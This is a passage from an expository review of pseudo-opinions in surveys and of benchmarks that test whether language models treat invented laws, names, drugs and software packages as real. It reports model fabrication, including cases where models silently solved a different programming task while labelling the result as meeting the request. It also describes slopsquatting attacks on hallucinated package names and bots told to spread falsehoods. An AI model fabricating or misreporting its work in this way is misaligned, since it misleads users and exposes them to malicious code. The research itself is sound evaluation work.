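They are almost equally good at telling real items from foils, but Person B is much readier to claim both. Someone who looked only at the foils would think B was far worse informed. Some researchers have subtracted F from H as a simple correction, but this also makes B look clearly worse. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the subtraction mixes up ability and readiness to claim.

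Applying the formulas to the students' overall rates gives a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about 0.41. As a group, they were poor at spotting the foils but fairly cautious, even though they claimed a quarter of them.

The method assumes that the familiarity of real items and of foils follows two bell curves of equal width, which yes-or-no answers cannot confirm. If the assumption is wrong, d′ will change with a person's readiness to claim, which it is supposed to exclude. The formulas also give no finite result for someone who claims no foils, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to score the person as having claimed half a foil.

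### Whether overclaimers know what they are doing

Paulhus and colleagues found that students who were good at telling real items from made-up ones tended to score higher on an intelligence test. Readiness to claim familiarity with items was linked to narcissism rather than intelligence, although the link was only moderate. Members of the students' small weekly discussion groups also rated those who claimed more as more boastful.

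In another experiment, the researchers warned some students that the list contained items that did not exist, and told others only that some items were very difficult. The warning made students more cautious. Students who were more narcissistic still claimed to know more than the others did, and they were more likely to say they had seen the warning, whether or not they had received it.

People can also exaggerate on purpose. When 76 students answered honestly and then tried to make the best possible impression, they claimed more the second time, even though they all knew about the foils. But they had also claimed a substantial number when their answers were anonymous and they had no reason to impress anyone. In the first study, how readily people claimed was not significantly related to a standard measure of deliberate impression management. Paulhus and colleagues conclude that habitual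 overclaimers mostly believe what they say.

Vanity is only part of the explanation, because some claims are probably ordinary mistakes. A student who half-remembered chlorine might easily think they recognised the foil "cholarine", or take it for a misprint. The researchers also had preliminary evidence of a general memory bias, unrelated to narcissism, that made some people more likely to find things familiar.

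These results do not transfer directly to opinion questions. A student who claims to have heard of cholarine has said something false, but a person who supports the Agricultural Trade Act has not claimed to have heard of it. Still, Bishop and colleagues had found that people who gave pseudo-opinions also tended to answer more of the other questions, as we would expect if they had a low criterion for answering.

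### Error, lie or reasonable inference

A pseudo-opinion is a lie only if the person knows that they have no opinion and pretends to have one. Some people do this, and Smith uses the term "disguised ignorance" for those who do not understand the question and pick an answer blindly to avoid saying "don't know". But the experiments with foils suggest that many false claims are sincere, and an anonymous online survey gives people little reason to pretend.

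Inferring a meaning from the name is often reasonable. People often form views of real bills from a title and a sentence or two, and nobody thinks this is dishonest. With an invented act, the inference goes wrong because the researcher has falsely implied that the act exists, and it would be odd to blame the respondent for trusting that.

*How We Do Things with Surveys* argues that whether an answer is an error depends on what the respondent was trying to do. In its example, someone crashes a car while rushing to vote and then tells a pollster that they voted. The answer is false, but it may be more informative than the truth if the pollster wants to know how seriously people take their civic duty.

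That is a fair defence of the respondent, but it does not make the poll valid. The slides by Andersen and colleagues cite a 2015 press release from Public Policy Polling, an American firm, with a headline that 41% of Donald Trump's supporters wanted to bomb the country from *Aladdin*. Some may have been expressing a general view about bombing, and others may have been guessing or joking. Either way, the figure does not measure support for a policy towards a country, because the country does not exist.

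Researchers could test whether a pseudo-opinion reflects anything true about the person. Andersen and colleagues give the example of someone who has never heard of nanotechnology but likes new technologies in general. If that person's answer about nanotechnology reflects this liking, it is a valid opinion on a broader subject, and people's answers about nanotechnology should correlate with their answers about new technologies. Andersen and colleagues doubt that the very fastest answers would pass such a test. An opinion on the Environmental Court might pass, since most people have some feelings about protecting the environment. The name of the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation gives people nothing to reason from, so an opinion on it is probably much closer to a guess.

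## What models do with invented names: the tests and their results

How often a language model treats an invented name as real depends on the model, the name and the question. In an April 2025 test, Mistral 7B, a small French model, treated 95% of one set of invented names as real. In a June 2026 test with different names and questions, it did so 34% of the time.

### Building a test

The invented names have to sound real. Bang and colleagues made theirs in two ways for NonExistentRefusal, a task in HalluLens. For one set, the "mixed" names, they took long lists of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines and swapped words between entries, which produced animals such as "Penapis lusitanica". They made 2,000 names in each of these four categories, or 8,000 in all.

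The "generated" names came from language models prompted to invent businesses, events and products. Models often identify their own inventions as not real, so testing a model on names it invented would give it an unfair advantage. To reduce this, two models proposed names and a third combined them, and the three models rotated through these roles. This gave 1,950 names, including the Storyhouse bookstore in Hong Kong.

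The researchers then check that the names are unused. Bang and colleagues compared the mixed names with their source lists and searched the web for the generated names.

They then put each name into a question worded as if the thing existed, such as "I'm curious about the animal Penapis lusitanica. What can you tell me?" They used ten versions of the question so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing.

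Finally, researchers have to determine whether each reply accepts the name as real. There are thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so they use another language model, called the *judge*. In HalluLens, the judge was a version of Meta's Llama, and it agreed with human readers about 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate a model that accepts 11% of the names from one that accepts 95%, but not to rank two models a couple of percentage points apart.

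### The 2025 results

The table gives the false acceptance rates for eight of the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested. The last column shows how often each model declined to answer a separate set of 5,000 short questions about facts in Wikipedia. All figures are percentages from April 2025, and newer models have since replaced every model in the table.

| Model | Mixed names accepted | Generated names accepted | Real-fact questions declined |
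|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.48 | 2.28 | 56.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 6.58 | 83.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.73 | 7.32 | 52.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.12 | 11.16 | 15.93 |
| GPT-4o | 65.89 | 18.74 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.86 | 14.77 | 20.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.08 | 10.43 | 63.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.74 | 77.98 | 7.77 |

Every model accepted the mixed names more often than the generated ones, possibly because mixed names contain real parts. A model that has read about a real genus can say something about an invented species in it, much as Germans could say something about an Environmental Court. A generated name like "Storyhouse" gives the model less related information to use. Bang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two sets of names also differ in subject.

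The number before the "B" in each Llama name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Size does not explain the results, since Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are equally large but accepted 41% and 67% of the mixed names. Llama-3.3-70B, the later model, also declined fewer questions about real facts (20% against 52%), so Meta seems to have made it answer more often in general.

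A general readiness to answer does not fully explain why models accept mixed names either. Claude 3 Haiku declined nearly two-thirds of the real questions but still accepted 69% of the mixed names. It did worst on plants and bacteria.

Newer results on the same task exist for a few small models. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports a false acceptance rate of 39.25% for LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another. The rate for Ling-mini-2.0, a more conventional model, was 80.20%. LLaDA's refusals were oddly uniform. Of the 1,215 refusals, 564 contained the phrase "As of now, there is no..." and another 297 used a stock sentence about a possible misunderstanding. The paper leaves open whether LLaDA's lower rate reflects better judgement of its own uncertainty or just a habit of refusing learned during fine-tuning.

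### Whether it exists, and what it is

Models are much less likely to accept an invented thing as real when asked directly whether it exists. Jung and Gonen asked 23 models several kinds of questions about the invented terms and names in PhantomBench. Six widely used small models wrongly accepted the invented thing in 16% of replies to questions such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?", compared with 33% of replies to "What does 'X' mean?"

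The gap is wider for some newer models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of a set of invented terms when asked whether they existed, and 42% when asked what they meant. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, the same two figures were 4% and 55% on its lowest effort setting, and acceptance reached 73% when it was asked where the invented thing was discovered or took place. So these models can often answer correctly when asked whether something exists, but they don't apply that answer when the question assumes it does.

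Questions about meaning may also be easier to answer plausibly, because a definition can be almost anything that fits the words, while a date must be specific. Jung and Gonen offer this as a possible explanation for the high rates on these questions and on open-ended questions about a term's uses or relatives.

PhantomBench reports much lower acceptance rates than HalluLens for the same models. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 49% of the names in HalluLens, averaged over its two sets, but 9% in PhantomBench. PhantomBench's average is lowered by its easy questions about existence, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B accepted only about half of the invented items even on questions about meaning. The names and the judges' instructions also differ, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. A false acceptance rate can therefore be used to compare models on one test, but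 it is almost no guide to how a model behaves in general.

All these models answered from memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search the web before they answer, often decline to answer when the search finds nothing. They expect searching to help less with rare subjects for which it finds a few poor matches, and with languages other than English. Hospitals and other places that handle confidential information may not allow web searches.

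### Invented diseases and drugs

About 30,000 of the terms in PhantomBench come from medical vocabulary. They include the nonexistent diseases "hemophilia lymphoma" and "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and made-up words such as "Clutterine". Jung and Gonen used about 1,000 medical terms to test whether models with extra medical training were better at spotting them.

Specialist training had mixed results. MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma, accepted 47% of the invented terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral 7B accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model. A legal model based on Mistral accepted 90% of invented legal terms, while the general model accepted 64%. Three pairs of small models are too few to show what specialist training usually does, but they show that it can make the problem worse.

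Some of the medical terms have a plausible meaning. The list includes "levamisole dermatitis", for example, which a doctor might reasonably take to mean a skin reaction to levamisole, a real drug. A model that explains the phrase this way is interpreting its words, but it would be making things up if it gave the condition's typical age of onset. Jung and Gonen count a reply as declining if it openly breaks the term down to guess at its meaning, and as a hallucination if it states a definition as fact.

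A model can also have a low rate on invented medicines because it refuses to discuss medicine. Bang and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 models declined every question about an invented medicine because they would not give information about real medicines either. Jung and Gonen compared invented terms with real ones for several general models but not for the medical models, so it is unclear whether MedGemma is better at recognising invented diseases or just more cautious.

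### Software that nobody has published

Programmers build software from *packages*, pieces of code that other people publish in online registries. Asking a model to use a package that does not exist is similar to asking it about an invented law, but the answer can do immediate damage. If models keep recommending the same invented package, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

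In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as written. Some were impossible in principle, such as counting exactly how many different values appear in a data stream with a tiny, fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package or feature that did not exist. A smaller group contained misspelled names and similar traps.

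Across all requests, 54% of replies contained fabricated code or claims, and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% avoided fabrication without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

The table shows how often models fabricated something, by size.

| Model size | Impossible in principle | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
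| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and over | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but only somewhat better at recognising packages that did not exist. One plausible reason is that textbooks explain why certain tasks are impossible, so a model can learn this from more training text, while hardly anything in that text will mention that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". When asked to use that package, 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

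Dasu and colleagues ran the smaller models in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect compression rather than size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison because they differ mainly in size, although only the larger one ran at full precision. On plausible nonexistent items, the smaller model fabricated 79% of the time and the larger 80%.

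Models caught obvious mistakes more often than plausible inventions. They handled 86% of misspelled package names correctly, but fabricated an answer to 94% of requests that named an invented JavaScript package.

### Answering a different question

In about 13% of the fabricated replies, models avoided the invented thing by solving a different programming task or dropping a requirement without telling the user. For example, a model asked for an exact count using very little memory might write a program that only estimates the count and label it exact. Most of these replies used real code that would run, and only the comments or explanation were false, so checking the package names against a registry would not reveal the problem.

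Jung and Gonen saw something similar with scientific terms. When they asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation", a model might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real, without mentioning that it had switched terms. Everything in such a reply may be true, but the user may still believe that the invented term is a name for the real complex. Their scoring does not cover this case properly, because the judge only decides whether the model declined.

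Another 19% of the fabricated programming replies warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but supplied the code anyway. Two-thirds gave no warning. These shares are approximate, because the judge and a human reader agreed on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a reply was a fabrication, a refusal or a correct answer.

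### Obscure people and fictional people

Tests with invented names leave out the many real people whom a model has barely encountered. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 36 models the names of 4,685 real people, organisations, tools and other things, each with a short description, and asked what the models knew. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of models that recognise a name. A judge credited a reply only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed from the description.

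Many of the people were obscure by this measure. On average, about one model in eight recognised a given gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about one in eleven recognised a given person from the long author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 report.

When they did not recognise someone, some models often replied "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography. They did so even though the prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they did not recognise the name, an instruction close to a don't-know filter. Li and Shi did not try the question without this instruction, so we cannot tell from their results how much it helped the other models.

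About a third of the replies that were not refusals contained no fact the judge could credit; some were vague and others false. The false ones are hard to catch with simpler software, because an invented biography of a computer scientist reads much like a real one. Li and Shi tried automatically scoring how close each reply was in meaning to a correct description. Replies that showed real knowledge averaged 0.88 and the others 0.80, but the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the two groups.

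Li and Shi also included 45 fictional names. Recognition was close to zero for the people and 6% for academic papers, whose descriptive titles make it possible to guess the contents. These figures don't measure how often models make things up, because NameRank gives zero both to a model that declines to answer and to one that invents a career. According to Li and Shi, smaller open-weight models were more likely to invent something.

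In another experiment, the researchers asked three leading models which of two names they knew more about. In 684 pairs that matched a fictional name with one the model knew, the model chose the fictional name only once. When both names were fictional, the models said at least 95% of the time that they recognised neither. As with direct questions about existence, models are good at rejecting invented names when the question is about familiarity.

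### Whether invented names are the harder case

Models may fabricate more about real but obscure things than about invented ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 350 short questions on five subjects. For art and research, they used the same question templates for invented works and for obscure real ones, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer less often, and fabricated more, when the work was real but obscure.

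Their explanation is that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a faint trace. A faint trace gives the model some chance of guessing correctly, and training may have encouraged it to try. They did not test this directly.

This finding and the strong correlation that Jung and Gonen found between refusals on invented concepts and refusals on rare ones can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Where models decline more often on invented things, they also tend to decline more often on rare things, but the two rates can still differ. If Fan and colleagues are right, a test with invented names will make a model look safer than it is with obscure real subjects, which users probably ask about far more often.

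### Names that turn out to exist

Bang and colleagues checked their mixed species names against a database of about 145,000 records and did no further search. A mixed name could belong to a real organism that the database lacks, and a model that described it correctly would then get a bad mark. Jung and Gonen searched a far larger collection, but it ends in 2023, so it lacks anything named since then. Their search can also miss a real phrase whose spelling differs slightly from the invented one. They give the example of "constantflow element", which differs from a real phrase by one space.

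An invented name can also become real after the test. Anyone can register an unused package name, and an attacker has a reason to choose one that models often recommend. The benchmark by Dasu and colleagues is therefore accurate only for the state of the registries when they built it.

### Hedged answers and the judge's instructions

Some replies are hard to classify as refusal or acceptance. When Bang and colleagues asked about "Koponeniella brandegeei", an invented plant, a Claude model called it a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide. The reply was cautious but still made up where the plant grows. Bang and colleagues counted replies like this as acceptance.

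The main tests use different criteria to judge replies. In HalluLens, the judge decides whether the reply treats the invented thing as real, while in PhantomBench, the judge decides whether the model declined to answer. A reply that gives no founding date but still treats an invented society as real could therefore get opposite marks on the two tests. Dasu and colleagues count a warning followed by code as a fabrication, which is stricter and probably right for a programmer who copies the code and skips the warning.

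Such instructions also matter for questions about real facts. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers and compared their labels with those of automatic judges. Some judges were told to penalise anything the reference answer did not support, which meant penalising true additional details. Telling them to look for false claims instead brought most of them closer to the human labels. Tests with invented names avoid this problem because there are no true details to add about the invented thing, but someone still has to decide what counts as accepting it as real.

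### Leaked questions

Once researchers publish a list of invented names, it can end up in the training data of later models. A model might then decline to answer because it has seen the list, or treat the names as familiar because they now appear online. Bang and colleagues deal with this by making new names for each evaluation. This makes it harder to repeat a test exactly, but the models ranked in roughly the same order across three sets of generated names. Jung and Gonen plan to release the program that makes their names so that others can generate new ones.

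Even with new names, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar questions until it learned to decline anything phrased like "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" The model would then do well on the new names without being any better at telling real brands from invented ones.

### Scoring well by refusing everything

To catch models that decline everything, Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable requests. Each differed from an impossible request by a small change, such as a real package in place of an invented one. The models wrongly refused once in 1,547 attempts at these requests, so the better models did not get their results by refusing indiscriminately.

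MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 23%, but on 28 of 361 requests it used up its whole text allowance deliberating and never answered. Eight of those 28 requests were solvable. With eight times the allowance, it still gave no answer to five of the 28.

Tests on real subjects show how far declining can lower an error rate. They bear on invented names only indirectly, because a question about a real subject has a right answer that the model might know. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks only about real things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave replies that matched the subject 38.8% of the time, but Llama made things up in 30% of its replies and Gemma in 59%. Almost all of that difference arose because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

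Refusals can also lower one measure of invention without changing another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models invent package names when the prompt doesn't include an invented one. It reports two rates: the share of recommended packages that are invented, and the share of replies that contain at least one invented package. Suppose a model replies to 100 requests with three packages each, and 30 of the replies contain one invented package. The rates are 10% and 30%. If the model instead declines 30 of the requests and otherwise behaves as before, the first rate stays at 10% but the second falls to 21%, because refusals still count as replies. The models in that study gave no usable code for between 1.27% and 31.51% of requests, so the choice of rate could affect how they compare.

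A model's caution on one test also doesn't reliably predict its caution on another. GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the questions about real subjects in *KGHaluBench*, which suggests that it is very cautious. In PhantomBench, on its lowest effort setting, it accepted more than half of the invented terms whenever the question was about their meaning, date or place. In the programming benchmark, it declined none of the solvable requests but fabricated an answer to 46% of the impossible ones.

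## Opinions from models on things that do not exist

The tests described so far gave models factual questions, whereas Bishop asked people whether they favoured or opposed a law. No published study appears to have asked language models this kind of question about an invented act, with and without a don't-know filter, and compared their answers with people's. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from ratings of invented products, refusals on ordinary opinion surveys and polls of simulated people.

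Two studies used invented political subjects for other purposes. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) compared real politicians with made-up ones, but the models only had to label the sentiment of a text. In *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), bots argued fluently with people about "Proposition 86", an invented measure to keep children off social media. The researchers had told the bots what the measure contained and which falsehoods to spread, so the study could not test whether a model would notice that it was invented.

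### Ratings of invented products and organisations

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It pairs obscure real supplements, skincare items, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations with invented ones that have similar-looking names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for "psyllium husk". Five models from OpenAI and Google rated both the real and the invented items from 1 to 7, for instance on how safe a chemical was around the home or how likely they were to buy from a company.

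In most trials the model answered as a *persona*, a person described in the prompt. One version of the prompt added that this person had never heard of the item, and the models still gave a usable rating in all but 13 of its 32,760 trials. About half of the trials in this version concerned invented twins, so the models rated invented things more than 99.9% of the time even if all 13 failures were in that half.

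This result can't be compared directly with the third of Americans who took a side on the Public Affairs Act. The scale had no "don't know" option, and the software cut replies off after a few words and retried once if a reply was unusable. Lee and colleagues also didn't survey people, so we don't know how many would have rated Psyllyer humb under the same conditions.

The ratings partly followed the names. When models answered without a persona, they rated the twins of things with a good record 0.79 points higher than the twins of things with a bad record, although no twin has a record. The twins' spelling probably still gave models some clue, as the name "Environmental Court" gave people one, though models and people may not reach their answers the same way.

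Models also rated real things differently from their twins when the prompt said that the person knew neither. To find out why, Lee and colleagues subtracted each twin's rating from the real item's rating. They called the average difference d₊ for items with a good record and d₋ for items with a bad one, and combined the two:

F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

F is the part of a real item's advantage that does not depend on its record, and S is the part that does. For brands, d₊ was 0.505 and d₋ was 0.631, so F is 0.568 and S is −0.063. Real companies did better than invented ones even when their record was bad. For household chemicals, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565, so F is −0.140 and S is 0.425, and the record mattered more. These interpretations assume that good and bad records move ratings by the same amount, and each kind of item had at most 16 pairs with a good record and 16 with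 a bad one.

In a separate check, two of the models never claimed to know a real item after the prompt said that the person had never heard of it. The models' ratings therefore differed between real and invented things even though their answers about familiarity did not. Some of that difference may come from spelling, since the invented twins did not match the real items perfectly.

### Three reasons for declining

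A model that declines to say whether it favours the Public Affairs Act might explain that it is an AI without opinions, that people disagree about the act, or that it can't find the act. Only the last explanation is evidence that the model detected that the act doesn't exist, and only if it doesn't give the same explanation for real acts.

OpenAI's early chatbots often gave the first explanation. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) had to ask them to pretend not to be AI before giving them personality questionnaires. By August 2023, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused to pretend.

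Other refusals depend on the topic. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested chatbots on conspiracy theories and found that they often avoided the political ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 36 questions with one of three nearly identical stock replies, which would fit an invented act as well as a real one.

People and models avoid some of the same questions for reasons unrelated to whether the subject exists. In a large European survey, 14.9% of respondents did not place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2% did not say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. People skipped these two questions most, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that at least one model completely refused each of them.

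A researcher could separate a model's reasons for abstaining by extending the matched pairs of real and invented titles to sets of three laws: one familiar and uncontroversial, one familiar but disputed, and one invented. If a model gives a view on both real laws but says it cannot find the invented one, it has probably detected something about the invented law's name.

### Refusals on opinion surveys

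Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. They measured the probability that a model's next token would be the letter of each answer option, rather than reading written replies. They calculated the model's "opinion" from the substantive options alone, and its refusal rate as the refusal option's share of the total probability on all the listed options.

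Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to "favour", 5% to "oppose", 5% to "refuse" and 80% to other openings, such as "As an AI". The method records an opinion that is two-thirds in favour and a refusal rate of 25%. It ignores the remaining 80%, although the user would most likely have seen a reply that began with one of those other openings.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method's results with what six models wrote in reply to 414 of the questions. The two differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13% for the largest. Santurkar and colleagues had reported few refusals, but the smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer up to 51% of the questions in its written replies. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to training that discouraged opinions on sensitive subjects, so the refusals are not evidence that models detect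 invented subjects.

The layout of the prompt also affected the recorded opinion. After a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without the sample. These models are several generations old, but reading only the first letter could still record support for an invented act from a model that would have gone on to write that no such act exists.

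### Synthetic respondents and "don't know"

A *synthetic respondent* is a model prompted to answer a survey as a described person. In 2025 Verasight, an American polling company, created 1,500 of them using details of people who had taken its surveys, and included "Don't know/not sure" as an option in a question about President Trump. About 3% of people said they didn't know when asked about Trump and about voting for Congress, but the best model almost never did, according to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025).

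The difference was much larger on a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Olson Zaltman's *The limits of synthetic research data* reports that 29% of people said "don't know", but none of the synthetic respondents did. Support for limiting the rules was 28% among people and 59% among synthetic respondents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially if synthetic surveys fail.

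*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a later attempt in which Verasight instructed the model to answer "don't know" 2–5% of the time on questions such as presidential approval and 18–35% of the time on obscure policies. A realistic share of "don't know" answers under that prompt would mostly reflect the researchers' own estimate. Morris and colleagues suggest that a separate stage might predict which people have no view.

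*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes a related proposal because models find it hard to "unknow" what a described person would not know. A second model would estimate the chance that someone with that person's background knows a given fact, and the system would accept the first model's answer with that probability. This might work for real facts, but nobody knows anything about an invented act, so the system would never produce a pseudo-opinion. A good simulation also has to reproduce people's readiness to answer without knowing.

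The usual scoring can hide a model's failure to abstain. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), for example, leaves out "don't know" answers before comparing people with models. A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever answering "don't know" for a person who had no opinion.

Synthetic respondents are also more regular than people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 of them from real participants in a European survey and measured how much variation in answers the described traits explained. As a share of the variation in people's answers, this was 19% for people, 47% for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running the same persona again added only 12% as much variation as the traits left unexplained among people. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of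 human belief systems*, similarly found that the opinions of personas from 28 models were much more closely linked to one another than those of real Americans.

Converse treated answers that change at random as a sign that people have no real view. That test would be misleading for a model, which can give the same answer about an invented act every time because its probabilities have not changed. Models can also be consistent when answering as themselves. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) repeatedly gave eight models a survey about whether the world is good, safe and interesting, and each model's answers varied little.

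Synthetic respondents also use less of the answer scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees on questionnaires about work. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers, a measure of their spread, averaged 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people. The narrower spread does not show that models chose the middle option in place of "don't know", as some people in Britain seem to have done. Overusing the middle option would narrow the spread, but so would choosing "agree" every time.

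### The overclaiming questionnaire

Speed also gave GPT-3.5 the overclaiming questionnaire, hoping to measure the model's tendency to make things up. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, with no false claims of familiarity, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because it clearly would not measure that tendency.

A perfect score on a published questionnaire is weak evidence that a model can recognise invented names, because the questionnaire may have been in its training data. Paulhus and colleagues had published the technique twenty years earlier, and articles about it identify some of the foils as fake. Speed thought contamination unlikely, partly because many of her tests were hard to find and the model's answers varied between sessions, though its overclaiming score stayed the same.

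The questionnaire also includes direct questions about familiarity. Models tend to answer these well, but new names can still cause errors. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked their five models whether they recognised 1,158 candidate twins, and discarded 697 because at least one model answered yes. This result is much less reassuring than GPT-3.5's perfect score, although the twins closely resembled real names. No single model's error rate need be close to 60%, because one false yes from any of the five was enough to discard a name.

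### Turning the survey experiments into prompts

Researchers could base a simple test for models on the survey experiments of the 1980s. They could independently vary whether the act is invented or real but obscure, whether the question includes a filter, and whether the model answers as itself or as a persona. This gives eight versions, and each of the three parts needs some adjustment to work with a model.

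| Choice | Example in a prompt | What is different with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented act | "Do you favour or oppose the [new invented name] Act?" | The famous invented acts are now in books and articles, so the name must be new |
| Real but obscure act | The same question about the Agricultural Trade Act | The model may have read about an act that hardly any respondent knew |
| Filter | "...or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" | "No opinion" does not show which reason for declining applies |
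| Persona | "Answer as this person", with a description | The prompt has to make clear whose view it asks for |

The real but obscure act needs the most care, because a model trained on government documents may be able to describe accurately what the act does. The researcher would first have to check which real acts the model can describe accurately, using separate conversations so that the check does not affect the answers.

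The question should also say as little as possible about the act. People can have a real preference about something that does not exist yet if it is described to them, and market researchers rely on this. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, for instance, covers questions about preferences among hypothetical autumn drinks. A model that gives an opinion on a described proposal is judging the description, not pretending to know an act from its name alone.

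A model can answer every version many times in fresh conversations, whereas each person in the original experiments got only one version. A thousand replies from one model about one act give a precise estimate of how that model responds to that name, but they are not equivalent to a thousand respondents, and the next name might produce a very different rate. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by basing their margins of error on the number of items rather than the number of replies. A test with many invented acts and a few replies about each would be more informative than one with a single act and thousands of replies.

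### Why a persona's pseudo-opinion can be accurate

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 synthetic respondents about an invented act without a filter, and 330 take a side. If the purpose is to predict how Americans around 1980 would have answered, that is a good result, because about a third of them took a side. A simulation in which all 1,000 correctly said there was no such act would predict this poorly. The output is a claim about how people answer surveys, so it can be true even though the act is not real.

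When an assistant speaks for itself, however, an opinion on the act is a fabrication. If a user asks whether the act deserves support and the assistant replies "I favour it", the reply falsely implies that the act exists and that the assistant has some basis for judging it. The reply doesn't represent the views of any group of people, so it would still be a fabrication even if the assistant gave such replies in exactly a third of conversations.

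An accurate simulation should match how people's answers change with the question, as well as the overall rate. The share of personas with an opinion should fall to about a tenth when the question includes a filter, and it should vary with the name of the act roughly as it does among people. A prompt that orders a third of the personas to answer would match the overall rate but probably miss the other two results. The evidence from zoning suggests that ordinary personas would give too many opinions, though nobody has tested this with an invented act.

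An accurate simulation would also reproduce the survey's faults. A client who wants to know what the public thinks of a law learns nothing from 330 pseudo-opinions, whether they come from people or from a model.

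## How a model tells a known name from an unknown one

Language models usually reject an invented name when asked directly whether it exists. A model that describes the same invented thing when asked a different question may therefore have the information it needs to decline. Researchers have looked for that information in the internal activity of several models and tested whether refusals depend on it.

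### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model used in most of this research, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a recognisable meaning, because the model spreads each piece of information over many of them.

Researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate and simpler network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary:

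x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the model's list, each d is a pattern, each a is the strength of that pattern, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token, hence the word "sparse". Researchers call the patterns *features* and infer what each one represents from the text that activates it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model knows a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma complete sentences about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. The "unknown" names also came from a database of real things, so the label describes only the model's knowledge, not whether the thing exists.

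They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and scored each feature by a simple difference:

s = f(unknown) − f(known)

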